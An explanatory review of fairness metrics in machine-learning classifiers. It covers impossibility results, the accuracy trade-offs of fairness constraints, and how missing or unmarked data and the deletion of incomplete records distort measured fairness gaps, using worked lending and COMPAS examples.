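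Chouldechova showed that unequal false positive rates (FPRs) can lead to unequal sentences. She considered a simple policy that gives defendants rated high-risk the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the FPR gap times the sentencing range. With a 20-percentage-point gap and a five-year range, the average difference is one year.

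Equal error rates have the opposite problem, because when base rates differ, the same prediction means different things in different groups. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) takes predictions of violent reoffending whose TPR is 4.3 times their FPR. At a base rate of 17.3%, the PPV is 47%, but at 5% it is 18%. If two groups had these base rates and the same error rates, a judge would have good reason to take a high-risk label more seriously in the group with the higher base rate. COMPAS's actual FPR for violent reoffending was 14.2% for black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants.

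Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They show that three conditions can all hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores for the two groups' positives, and equal average scores for their negatives. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. Suppose the lender's repayers average 0.7 in both groups. Defaulters must then average 0.30 in group A, where the base rate is 0.5, and about 0.13 in group B, where it is 0.3, so the third condition fails.

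Matsui Smola and Smola extend this to demographic parity. If base rates differ between two groups, a calibrated score's average also differs between them, so the score cannot have the same distribution in both.

### Longer checklists

An auditor who responds to these conflicts by checking more metrics may still miss differences between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a model can pass any finite list of criteria while the groups still differ in a way that another criterion would detect. For example, a lender might compare selection rates at cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7, find no gap at either, and miss one at 0.65. Unlike the earlier results, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

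The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness. But it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody minds. A short list can also go a long way. On COMPAS, the difference that remained after the two most informative criteria was too small to measure. (Those criteria were mathematical summaries of the data, though, not familiar metrics such as demographic parity.)

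Adjusting a model's cut-offs by group can narrow the gap on one fairness metric much more than on another. Narla adjusted models' cut-offs to satisfy one constraint at a time. For one model of medical care use, the demographic parity constraint cut the demographic parity gap by 81%, while the equalised odds constraint cut the equalised odds gap by 12%. For a model of student performance, the figures were 9% and 64%. The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the medical model's equalised odds gap was only 0.034 before the adjustment.

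*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports strong disagreement among metrics for two face-recognition models, but this is weak evidence. The paper groups people by the first letter of their names, and accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate all rank the four groups in the same order. The high disagreement score may come largely from comparing accuracy, where higher is better, with error rates, where lower is better.

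### When approximate fairness is enough

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few organisations need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, ask what happens if small gaps are acceptable. They first consider FPR, false negative rate and accuracy. If each may differ by up to γ between groups whose base rates differ by d, the share of all combinations of FPR and false negative rate that remain possible is:

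4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

For the lender, d is 0.2. A tolerance of one percentage point leaves 19% of combinations, and five points leave 75%. These shares overstate the lender's useful options because they include many combinations that no lender would want, such as those with error rates of 50%.

Bell and colleagues find a similar pattern when they replace accuracy with PPV. With a five-point tolerance, many combinations remain if the base rates differ by less than 20 points, especially if both are near 50%. They then searched real data from five sources for a set of people to select that kept the gaps in FPR, false negative rate and PPV small, with at most 70% of selections correct. For employment in New York, they found such sets at every size they tried, whether they grouped people by sex or race. For a Ukrainian-language exam, they found none when comparing girls and boys, although the base rates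 were only 6.4 points apart (4.3% and 10.7%).

The search used the true outcomes, which would not be available to a real model. Finding a suitable set therefore doesn't show that a model could be trained to select it. A failed search is more informative, since it suggests that no model of that precision could meet the tolerances on those data.

The equation for the gaps also covers demographic parity, which was not among those constraints. The lender could split its limit of 0.12 into a demographic parity gap and an equalised odds gap of 0.06 each. For instance, it could have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 in group A, and a TPR of 0.82 and an FPR of 0.22 in group B. The selection rates would be 46% and 40%, and TPR − FPR would still be 0.6 in both groups. Whether the lender can achieve these rates depends on how good its scores are.

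Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The two papers are compatible, and the practical disagreement is about how large a gap people should accept. Some newer methods are designed to reach such compromises. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) presents a method that adjusts a trained model's outputs to approximately meet demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity, while keeping accuracy as high as possible.

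### The accuracy cost of each constraint

A perfect model already satisfies equalised odds, so that constraint does not reduce its accuracy. But a perfect lender would have to make 200 wrong decisions among its 2,000 applicants to reach demographic parity, which would lower its accuracy from 100% to 90%.

For an imperfect model, the accuracy lost in reaching parity depends on whose decisions change. A lender that wants the highest accuracy approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. If it also approves someone with a 45% chance, the probability that the decision is correct falls from 55% to 45%. For someone with a 20% chance, it falls from 80% to 20%. If the lender starts with the applicants closest to 50%, the first changes towards parity therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, and later ones reduce it more.

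Any model that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equal opportunity and predictive equality, so the best model under either of those metrics performs at least as well as the best model under equalised odds. Equalised odds can require a lender to predict less well for one group. In Matsui Smola and Smola's experiments, it lowered TPR − FPR only for the group that was easier to predict. Better data on the other group might avoid that loss.

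Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe the best possible trade-offs between a decision-maker's goals and any single measure of group fairness. These trade-offs form a Pareto frontier, where no other rule does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off for each group to people's probability of a positive outcome, whichever technique produced the rule. In a test on the Adult dataset, an algorithm without access to the protected attribute still learned to approximate separate cut-offs, presumably because other features revealed the group.

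Some of these rules are hard to defend. If a treatment saves sick patients but harms healthy ones, and the aim is to equalise average benefit, the frontier can include a rule that treats the patients in one group who are least likely to be sick. The theorem covers one fairness measure at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalised odds.

The accuracy lost in narrowing fairness gaps varies widely. On COMPAS, the method in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) tied for the smallest equalised odds gap, and its accuracy was within 0.003 of the highest. In Narla's study, the demographic parity gaps of three models of bar exam results all fell by 96% to 97%, but one model lost 0.010 in accuracy and the others lost 0.148 and 0.159. Those losses do not come only from narrowing the gaps, because the procedure also replaced the default cut-offs with ones that maximise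 balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds that a recidivism model appears to lose accuracy when it must satisfy demographic parity, especially for black and Hispanic people, but argues that this loss is overstated. One general reason for caution is that accuracy here means agreement with recorded outcomes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model can lose accuracy by agreeing less with a biased record.

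A model that is short of the frontier can become both fairer and more accurate. Bhatti and colleagues saw a trade-off between fairness and accuracy on German credit but no clear one on Adult or COMPAS, where fairer models were often more accurate too. Poor handling of missing data can leave a model short of the frontier, and better handling might then improve both.

### The constant-classifier check

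A constant classifier, such as a lender that approves everyone, has no gap between groups on any of these metrics, and training can produce one by accident. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 46% of the cases were positive. Training settled after about 400 passes through the data when the required selection rate in each group was 50%. When the required rate was 90%, training ran more than ten times as long without meeting its stopping condition, and the resulting model gave everyone the same prediction.

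Partial versions are harder to notice. Suppose the lender ignores its model for a random half of applicants and simply refuses them, or simply approves them:

| Policy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Selection ratio (B ÷ A) | TPR − FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model for everyone | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 82% |
| Refuse a random half | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 71% |
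| Approve a random half | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 61% |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 60% |
| Approve everyone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |

Both random policies halve the gaps, and approving a random half even lifts the ratio above four-fifths. Neither corrects anything in the model.

Narla found a similar problem in a real lending dataset. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The demographic parity constraint reduced this ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted.

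An imputation method that destroys the information in an important feature can also shrink the gaps by making predictions more alike. Accuracy helps to detect this, but only when compared with the accuracy of a constant classifier. Refusing everyone is 60% accurate for this lender, and predicting that nobody in Adult earns over $50,000 is about 76% accurate. TPR − FPR within each group is a more direct check, because it is zero for any constant classifier, whatever the base rate.

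## Finding out which values are missing, and for whom

Whether deleting or filling in values will distort a fairness metric depends on whose values are missing, so an analyst should find that out before changing the data. Most of the work is counting. The analyst calculates the share of missing values in each column, then repeats the calculation by protected group, by true outcome, and by group and outcome together. Suppose some incomes are missing from the file of the lender with 2,000 applicants:

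| Share with no income on file | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 4% (20 of 500) | 20% (60 of 300) | 10% (80 of 800) |
| Would default | 16% (80 of 500) | 6% (40 of 700) | 10% (120 of 1,200) |
| All applicants | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 10% (200 of 2,000) |

Group B's repayers lack an income five times as often as group A's, but a table by group alone, or by outcome alone, would show 10% missing in every row. If the lender dropped the incomplete records, the base rate would rise from 50% to 53% in group A and fall from 30% to 27% in group B.

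Some differences in missing data between groups arise by chance, especially when the groups are small. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) therefore applied a significance test when they compared incomplete records across groups. The disadvantaged group had more incomplete records in four of six combinations of dataset and attribute, and in two of three comparisons using two attributes at once, such as black women against white men. Their largest table has 378,817 records, enough for even a trivial difference to be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters too.

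Missingness can also differ by outcome in real data. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, built a dementia risk score from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. They found that missing values in the score's predictors were associated with later dementia.

### Columns that go missing together

Columns that are often blank in the same records may be blank for the same reason. In the Adult dataset, the type of employer and the occupation are each missing in about 6% of records. If the gaps were unrelated, about 0.4% of records would lack both, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that about 6% do. They suggest that people did not answer the questions. Some of these people may instead have had no job, in which case there is no true occupation to recover.

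The table doesn't show why a value is missing, so the analyst has to ask how the data were collected. Besides skipped questions and abandoned forms, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list questions that don't apply to everyone, questions deliberately put to only a random subset, unreadable answers, and valid answers lost by staff or equipment.

The US High School Longitudinal Study shows why the cause matters. In the parent survey, students from under-represented minorities generally have 6 to 7 percentage points more missing values than white and Asian students, but the difference is much larger for questions about a second caregiver. *Fairness without Imputation* gives these missing rates:

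| Variable | White and Asian students | Under-represented minorities | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's mathematics identity | 4.8% | 7.8% | 3.0 |
| Student's confidence in mathematics | 14.0% | 20.1% | 6.1 |
| First caregiver's education | 22.8% | 29.8% | 7.0 |
| Second caregiver's education | 35.8% | 51.0% | 15.2 |

The paper's explanation is that more of the minority students live in single-parent families. If a student has no second caregiver, filling in a second caregiver's education would add a parent to the data who doesn't exist.

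Mathematics identity is missing for 10.6% of boys and 9.3% of girls, and both rates are higher than the rate in either racial category. The comparison by race must therefore leave out some students with many more missing values, presumably including those whose race is missing.

### Random within groups but not overall

Combining groups can create a pattern in the missing values or hide one. *Fairness without Imputation* proves that data can be MCAR (missing completely at random) within each group but not overall, and also the reverse. The proof uses two invented examples. Here they are with 100 applicants per group, each with a low or a high income:

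| | Low incomes missing | High incomes missing | True share with high income | Share among recorded incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCAR within groups:** A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone | 18% | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| **MCAR overall:** A | 80% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the upper example, an applicant's income has no effect on whether it is missing within each group. But group A has most of the high incomes and most of the missing incomes, so high incomes are missing far more often overall than low ones. An analyst who has the group column can correct for this, because the data are MAR (missingness depends only on observed data). Without that column, the data are MNAR (missingness depends on unobserved values).

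The lower example is worse for a fairness audit. Among the recorded incomes, the overall share of high incomes is correct at 50%, but the share is 75% in group A and 33% in group B, when the true share is 50% in both. An audit that checked only the combined data would miss these errors.

### What statistical tests can show

The best-known test for MCAR is Little's, from 1988. It groups records by which columns are missing and checks whether the averages of the remaining columns differ between groups by more than chance would explain. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied it to Adult, the COMPAS data and a list of Titanic passengers, and it rejected MCAR for all three (p < 0.001).

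A rejection is good evidence against MCAR, but it does not show how much any fairness metric will change. A pass is harder to interpret, because the test compares only averages and may miss a real difference in a small dataset. The test also cannot use the missing values themselves, so the data would usually pass if low earners withheld their incomes and income were unrelated to every other column.

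No test on the observed data can distinguish values missing at random (MAR) from values missing not at random (MNAR). Suppose a lender has 100 applicants who match on every other column. Sixty report an income, half of them low and half high, and 40 leave it blank. If the 40 are also half low and half high, low and high incomes are equally likely to be missing, which is consistent with MAR. If all 40 have low incomes, 57% of low incomes are missing and no high ones are, so the data are MNAR. The lender's file is identical in both cases. To find out which is true, the lender would need outside information, such as tax records or follow-up calls to some of the 40.

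### Causal diagrams of missingness

An analyst can draw their assumptions about why values are missing as a causal diagram. Each variable is a point, arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra point represents whether a value is observed. *Zero Inflation as a Missing Data Problem* (Phung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw Rubin's three mechanisms this way. Under MCAR, for example, no arrow runs from the data to the extra point.

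The diagram shows which quantities are recoverable, meaning that some estimate of them would approach the true value as the data grew. For example, if people hide their age because they are under 20, the true distribution of ages is not recoverable.

Goel and colleagues apply this method to files that contain only the people whom an earlier decision favoured, such as applicants who got a loan. What the lender can recover depends on how it made those decisions:

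| Basis of past decisions | Chance of repaying, given features and group | Mix of features among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Software used only recorded features | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person also used an unrecorded factor that affects repayment only through recorded features | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person also used an unrecorded factor that affects repayment directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

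If software decided who got a loan using only recorded features, approved and refused applicants with the same features have the same chance of repaying. The lender can then estimate that chance from the approved applicants, as long as it sometimes approved applicants of that kind. A human decision-maker may also use information that isn't in the data. For example, a judge can see whether a defendant's family has come to court, which may affect both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. Released and detained defendants with the same recorded features may therefore differ in how they would behave if released, even when an algorithm advises the judge.

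Demographic parity depends on the mix of features among all applicants, because that mix affects a new model's selection rates. A lender that kept no records of refused applicants needs outside data to estimate those rates.

Goel and colleagues also tested how much such missing records can matter. They deleted the training records of people to whom a first model gave a low chance of the favourable outcome, then trained a new model with a method that reweights records to reduce the demographic parity gap. On test data with nothing deleted, the absolute gap for Adult was 0.24, compared with 0.07 when the training data were complete. For COMPAS, it was 0.23 compared with 0.12.

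Drawing these diagrams requires knowledge of the subject. If skill determines test scores, rather than the scores determining the outcome, one arrow changes direction, and an estimate that was sound under the original diagram may be wrong.

### Gaps that carry no mark

All these checks rely on missing values being marked as missing. Guha and colleagues' method, for example, finds only cells that are explicitly empty. But a database may show zero hospital visits for someone whose visits nobody recorded, and an online form may store the first option in a menu when an applicant skips the question.

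A missing value can also be informative. In UK Biobank, a missing age at death for a parent usually means the parent is still alive, so Kavaklı and Tek gave these cases a separate code, below the range of real ages. They also split multiple-choice questions into one column per option. A zero meant the participant had not chosen that option, while participants who skipped the question got a missing value in every column.

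Phung and colleagues study false zeros in records of bloodstream infections among patients who use a catheter outside hospital. When there is too little information to tell whether a patient had an infection, the record often shows "no infection". If 10% of patients have a recorded infection, the true rate could be 10% if every patient was checked, or 20% if only half were. Phung and colleagues prove that the data alone cannot identify the true rate, even if the unchecked patients are a random sample.

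When a dataset doesn't show which patients were checked for an infection, analysts can estimate the share who were by using a proxy, a column that gives imperfect information about who was checked. Suppose 90% of checked patients and 20% of unchecked ones have a follow-up note, and 55% of all patients have one. Then half of the patients must have been checked (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55). If 10% of all patients have a recorded infection, the true infection rate is 20%, provided the checked patients are a random sample. The 90% and 20% figures must come from another source. Without them, the method can only narrow the range of possible answers.

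A simpler check is to compare recorded rates with outside figures. In one set of health records, *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) found no diagnoses of anaemia, depression or high blood pressure, against expected rates of 17.8%, 19% and 70%. Rates of zero for such common conditions suggest the data are missing. A smaller shortfall would be harder to interpret, because the patients might be healthier than the comparison population.

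### When one group's records are less complete

False zeros affect fairness metrics when they are more common in one group. US local governments, for instance, often have medical claims data for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income people, but not for the privately insured. In a model that predicts child neglect, a privately insured parent may appear never to have needed mental health care. In *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) analyse this problem by assuming that each true value may be replaced by an unmarked zero, with a probability that depends on the person's group. They select the people with the highest predicted risk, so here a higher selection rate is usually a disadvantage.

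In one linear model, where both groups have the same true features, false zeros in one feature reduce its weight and shift weight to correlated features. The group with more false zeros usually has predictions closer to the average, so fewer of its members exceed a high cut-off. The reverse can happen if the features are related unusually, for example if two features both raise risk but are strongly negatively correlated.

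To test this on realistic data, Akpinar and colleagues used COMPAS, German credit and the newer census data from California, with artificial outcomes that followed a linear formula. They changed up to 90% of one feature's values to zero in one group at a time. In the census data, false zeros for education or weekly hours lowered the affected group's selection rate, whether that group was men or women. On COMPAS, changing prior convictions to zero in one group made the model select fewer of its members as high-risk, and therefore more people from outside it.

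They also used real outcomes from a US county to predict which newborns child protective services would remove from their families within three years. When they set the behavioural health data of privately insured mothers to zero, the model selected families on Medicaid about 10% more often. Selection of black families also rose, because more of them were on Medicaid. The true effect of under-reporting may be larger, since the original data probably already lacked many records for the privately insured. (The county programme that inspired this model offers voluntary help, so selection there could be an advantage.)

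Standard remedies did not reliably help. Dropping the hours column from the census data raised women's selection rate, because the model no longer used their shorter average hours (35.4 a week, versus 40.1 for men). Imputing every zero in the COMPAS conviction counts gave convictions to many people who had none, and the affected group went from under-selected to over-selected. Training only on records with nonzero counts recovered the correct weights but increased the disparity, because the false zeros were still in the data at prediction time.

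Akpinar and colleagues' method starts by estimating each group's reporting rate, the share of values recorded correctly. During training, the method adjusts the model's measured error to equal, on average, the error on the true data. At prediction time, it replaces each zero with the estimated average true value among people with a recorded zero. For example, suppose 100 defendants have 160 recorded convictions and the reporting rate is 80%. The true total is then about 200, so about 40 convictions are missing. If 50 defendants have a recorded zero, the method assigns each of them 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 convictions.

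On COMPAS, the method reduced the disparity considerably with no visible loss of accuracy. The test was favourable, though, because the false zeros occurred at random within the group, as the estimate of the reporting rate assumes. Real under-reporting may depend on the hidden values.

Later work extends the problem to other kinds of records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) builds knowledge about unreported crime into a prediction model, aiming to improve fairness while limiting the loss of accuracy. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examines how delays in receiving data affect measured disparities.

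## Deleting incomplete records

Many statistical packages default to listwise deletion, which drops every incomplete record. Bhatti and colleagues cite a review of published studies in which 81% of the studies used it. Fairness researchers may delete records without meaning to. In *Missing the missing values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2021) found that, of four fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairness-Comparison dropped incomplete rows, Themis-ML dropped incomplete columns, and Aequitas was designed for data that users had already cleaned. If a toolkit drops incomplete rows from a whole dataset, it deletes records from the training data, which changes the model, and from the test data, which changes only the measurement.

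### Deletion from the test data

The effect on measured rates depends on how many records remain in each cell of the confusion matrix. Suppose that, within one group, deletion keeps a share a of the true positives, b of the false negatives, c of the false positives and d of the true negatives. An auditor who uses the remaining records will measure:

measured TPR = (a × TP) / (a × TP + b × FN)

measured FPR = (c × FP) / (c × FP + d × TN)

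measured selection rate = (a × TP + c × FP) / (a × TP + b × FN + c × FP + d × TN)

After incomplete records are deleted, the measured true positive rate (TPR) matches its value before deletion if, among applicants who repay, the same share of records survives for those the model approved as for those it refused. The false positive rate (FPR) is correct if the same holds among applicants who default, and the selection rate is correct if it holds among all applicants. When values are missing completely at random (MCAR), all three conditions hold on average.

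Now take the lender with 2,000 applicants. Suppose deletion keeps 90% of group B's true positives, 50% of its false negatives and every other record in both groups:

| Group B | All records | Complete records |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 210 | 189 |
| False negatives | 90 | 45 |
| False positives | 70 | 70 |
| True negatives | 630 | 630 |
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Selection rate | 0.28 | 0.28 |
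| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Group A's TPR is 0.80, so the equal opportunity gap falls from 0.10 to about −0.01. An auditor would conclude that repayers have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but the model has not changed and still refuses 30% of B's repayers. The demographic parity gap stays near 0.22 because deletion removed similar shares of B's approved applicants (21 of 280, or 7.5%) and refused applicants (45 of 720, or 6.3%). The equalised odds gap also stays at 0.10, because the FPR gap has not changed.

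Other patterns of deletion distort other metrics:

| Records deleted | Equal opportunity gap | Predictive equality gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10% of true positives and 50% of false negatives, group B only | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| The same shares in both groups | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 4% of A's repayers, 16% of A's defaulters, 20% of B's repayers, 6% of B's defaulters | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

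The equal opportunity gap shrinks by almost a third even if both groups lose the same share of true positives and the same share of false negatives. The last row uses the missing incomes from the lender's file, where 10% of each group had no income recorded. It assumes that among people with the same group and outcome, missingness is unrelated to the model's decision. The error rates are then correct, but the base rates move apart and the demographic parity gap grows. To find out which metrics deletion distorts, an auditor should therefore compare the share of incomplete records across each combination of group, outcome and prediction.

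Missing values can be linked to predictions. For example, repayers who are new in their jobs may be more likely to leave the income box empty, and the model may give them low scores because they are new. The data can still be MAR (missingness depends only on observed data) if the lender knows how long everyone has been in their job. But if missingness depends only on the group, every rate within each group remains unbiased.

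Martínez-Plumed and colleagues raise the more basic objection that testing only on complete records omits some of the people the model will affect, such as loan applicants who leave their income blank. They recommend testing every model on all the records, even if the analyst trained it on only some of them.

### Deletion from the training data

Deleting incomplete records leaves the model with less to learn from, and the share of records lost can be larger than the share of values missing from each column. If a table has 20 columns and each lacks 5% of its values independently of the others, only 36% of the records are complete. Losing records also tends to matter more for a small group, whose patterns the model may already struggle to learn. Bhatti and colleagues point out that if one group loses many more records than another, the model may predict better for the group with more records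 left.

Arif Khan and colleagues removed values from seven complete datasets to measure the effect of deleting incomplete records. Deletion lowered the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the drop was largest on small datasets. On a diabetes dataset with 952 people, F1 fell by as much as 0.1 when the values were MNAR (missing depending on unobserved values). Deletion also made predictions for the same person less consistent on those data when the researchers retrained the model on different random samples.

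Even when many records remain, deletion can change the groups' shares of the data and their base rates. In the first example, group B's share of the lender's data falls from 50% to 48%, and its base rate falls from 30% to 25%.

Deletion can change the effective cut-off that applicants face, even if the lender keeps the same numerical cut-off. In the earlier example of missing incomes, deletion leaves 80% of group B's repayers but 94% of its defaulters. If missingness depends only on group and outcome, the odds of repayment (repayers per defaulter) among B's remaining applicants with any given features are 0.80 ÷ 0.94 = 0.85 times the true odds. In group A, where 96% of repayers and 84% of defaulters remain, they are 1.14 times the true odds.

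An applicant with a true 50% chance of repaying would then score 46% in group B and 53% in group A. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 50%, applicants in B will in effect need a true chance of at least 54%, and those in A at least 47%. This can happen even if the model has no group column, as long as the group can be inferred from other columns. A model with no information about the group would be unaffected in this example, because 90% of all repayers and 90% of all defaulters remain.

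Deletion does less harm to the scores if missingness depends only on the features, not on the outcome. Suppose low earners often hide their incomes, but among people with the same features, repayers and defaulters hide them equally often. The complete records then still show the correct chance of repayment for each set of features, even though the data are MNAR, and a flexible model with enough data can learn it. Deleting incomplete records from the test data could still distort the fairness metrics, because it would remove many people with low incomes and probably low scores.

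Applying a fairness method after deleting incomplete records does not necessarily correct the problem. Many such methods assume that nobody has selectively removed records, and Goel and colleagues warn that the methods may give unpredictable results when this assumption is false.

Deletion can also reduce a gap. Arif Khan and colleagues saw this in a bank's marketing data, in scenarios where people from disadvantaged groups withheld information that could hurt their chances. Deleting their records presumably removed many unfavourable examples from the disadvantaged group. In some comparative experiments, including Bhatti and colleagues', gaps were smallest after deletion, often with some loss of accuracy.

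Dropping the incomplete columns instead of the incomplete records keeps every record but loses the information in those columns. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained decision trees on six datasets and found an average accuracy of 78% without the incomplete columns and 77% with them. The average demographic parity gap also barely changed. But there were large changes in individual datasets. On a list of Titanic passengers, dropping age, fare and port of embarkation cut the gap in predicted survival between first class and the other classes from 0.35 to 0.17. It also raised the gap between women and men from 0.67 to 0.90, presumably because the trees relied more on sex without those columns.

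### The claim that incomplete records are fairer

The best-known argument against deletion in fairness research is that it throws away the fairest records. In their 2019 paper, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared complete and incomplete records in Adult, COMPAS and the Titanic list, using two protected attributes in each. The incomplete records had the smaller demographic parity gap in all six comparisons. The 2021 version added datasets on autism screening, credit card approvals and young offenders in Catalonia, and the incomplete records had the smaller gap in ten of 12 comparisons:

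| Dataset and attribute | Gap in complete records | Gap in incomplete records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.199 | 0.112 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.119 | 0.024 |
| Titanic, sex | 0.546 | 0.473 |
| Autism screening, ethnicity | 0.297 | 0.206 |
| Young offenders, nationality | 0.119 | −0.003 |
| Credit approval, ethnicity | 0.194 | −0.348 |
| Credit approval, sex | 0.025 | 0.179 |

These gaps are differences in base rates, calculated from recorded outcomes rather than a model's predictions. In the Adult dataset, for example, the share of people earning more than $50,000 was 20 percentage points higher among men than among women in the complete records, but 11 points higher in the incomplete ones.

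Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report an average gap of 0.10 for incomplete records and 0.19 for complete ones. But the average of 0.10 includes negative gaps, so the −0.348 for credit approval offsets positive gaps elsewhere. The averages of the absolute gaps are much closer, at 0.16 and 0.19. The credit approval figures are also unreliable, because only 27 of the 690 records are incomplete. Deleting the incomplete records hardly changes the gaps in these datasets. In all 12 comparisons, the gap among complete records was within about 0.013 of the gap among all records.

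Arif Khan and colleagues object to calling records fair. They see fairness as a property of a model, which includes or excludes people through its decisions, and not of the people in its data. They reinterpret the result as evidence that leaving out incomplete records can make a model less fair. Their correction to the wording is reasonable, but the 2019 and 2021 comparisons of recorded outcomes cannot show what a model would learn from those outcomes.

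Bhatti and colleagues suggest another explanation for the small gaps. Incomplete records may contain more people with a low chance of the favourable outcome in both groups, which limits how far the groups' rates can differ. Suppose 30% of men and 20% of women have high incomes among the complete records, and 12% and 8% among the incomplete ones. The gap falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but women's rate is two-thirds of men's in both cases. The explanation is plausible for Adult, where "never married" is the most common marital status among the incomplete records, because many of those people are probably young and earn little. Comparing ratios as well as differences would help test it.

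Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did also train models. They set aside a quarter of each dataset for testing, including both complete and incomplete records, and trained decision trees on four versions of the rest. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results over the 12 comparisons:

| Training records | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77% | 0.20 |
| Complete only | 77% | 0.20 |
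| Incomplete only | 67% | 0.11 |
| Random sample of complete records, as many as the incomplete ones | 71% | 0.16 |

The trees trained only on incomplete records had the smallest gap in 11 of 12 comparisons. A small sample of complete records also reduced the gap, so much of this effect came from having few records to learn from. The 2019 paper played down this explanation, but the 2021 version calls sample size "the key factor".

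The low accuracy of the trees trained on incomplete records is a further reason for doubt. In four of the six datasets, these trees were either less accurate than always predicting the more common outcome, or at most about two percentage points better. Their gaps may be small only because they learned very little. Comparing training on all records with training on complete ones is more useful for someone deciding whether to delete incomplete records, and the average gap and accuracy were the same for both.

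In the Aalto University master's thesis *Missing Fairness*, Fricke (2020) tested the 2019 finding on a large set of self-reported law school applications from a US website, with many missing values. Fricke trained several models and found significantly less measured discrimination in the subset with missing values. The pattern is therefore not confined to the original datasets, although applicants who post their results online may differ from other applicants. Incomplete records are worth keeping because they contain information and because the model will have to make decisions about similar people. Neither study supports keeping them on the grounds that they are inherently fairer.

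### From complete cases to the whole population

An auditor who has only complete records can try to correct the measurement by giving some of them more weight. If people in some category have a 50% chance of having a complete record, each of their complete records should count twice. In the lender example, the 189 remaining true positives would each get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9 and the 45 false negatives a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5. The weighted counts of 210 and 90 restore group B's TPR of 0.70.

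In practice, the auditor has to estimate the chance that a record is complete, and the estimate may be wrong. Zhang and Long worked out how far the resulting fairness gap could be from the true gap, which is the one the model would have across the whole population if every value were known. They mainly measure the absolute difference between two groups' overall error rates, but they note that their proofs can be adapted to false positive and false negative rates.

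Their upper limit on the error has two parts for each group:

error in the measured gap ≤ mismatch in A + mismatch in B + sampling term for A + sampling term for B

The mismatch is the distance between the group's true distribution and the distribution of its weighted complete records. Here distance means the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It is zero if the weights are exactly right, and with wrong weights it remains however many records the auditor collects. The sampling term shrinks as the number of complete records grows, roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number in that group. The smaller group therefore usually limits the precision of the result. (Zhang and Long's published formula combines the sampling terms slightly differently, but they depend on the data in the same way.)

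The limit holds with a high probability that the auditor chooses, such as 95%, and under any missing-data mechanism. Its usefulness depends on whether the auditor can find good weights:

- **MCAR:** equal weights are correct, so the auditor can use the complete records as they are.
- **MAR:** the auditor can estimate the weights from observed data, provided the model of missingness is right.
- **MNAR:** the weights depend on values that nobody recorded, so the auditor needs further assumptions.

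Poor weights can be worse than none, because they can increase the mismatch. Zhang and Long also proved that even perfect weights leave some error, which in general cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of complete records. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many complete records. Their proof guarantees this lower limit on the error with a probability of only 7 in 1,440, but the average error in their simulations was always above it.

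To see whether the upper limit was useful, Zhang and Long simulated two groups of 50,000 people each, with missingness that depended only on the group. The limit placed the true gap, which was about 0.13, between 0 and 0.25. That range would let an auditor rule out an extremely unfair model but not a moderately unfair one, even with a very large dataset.

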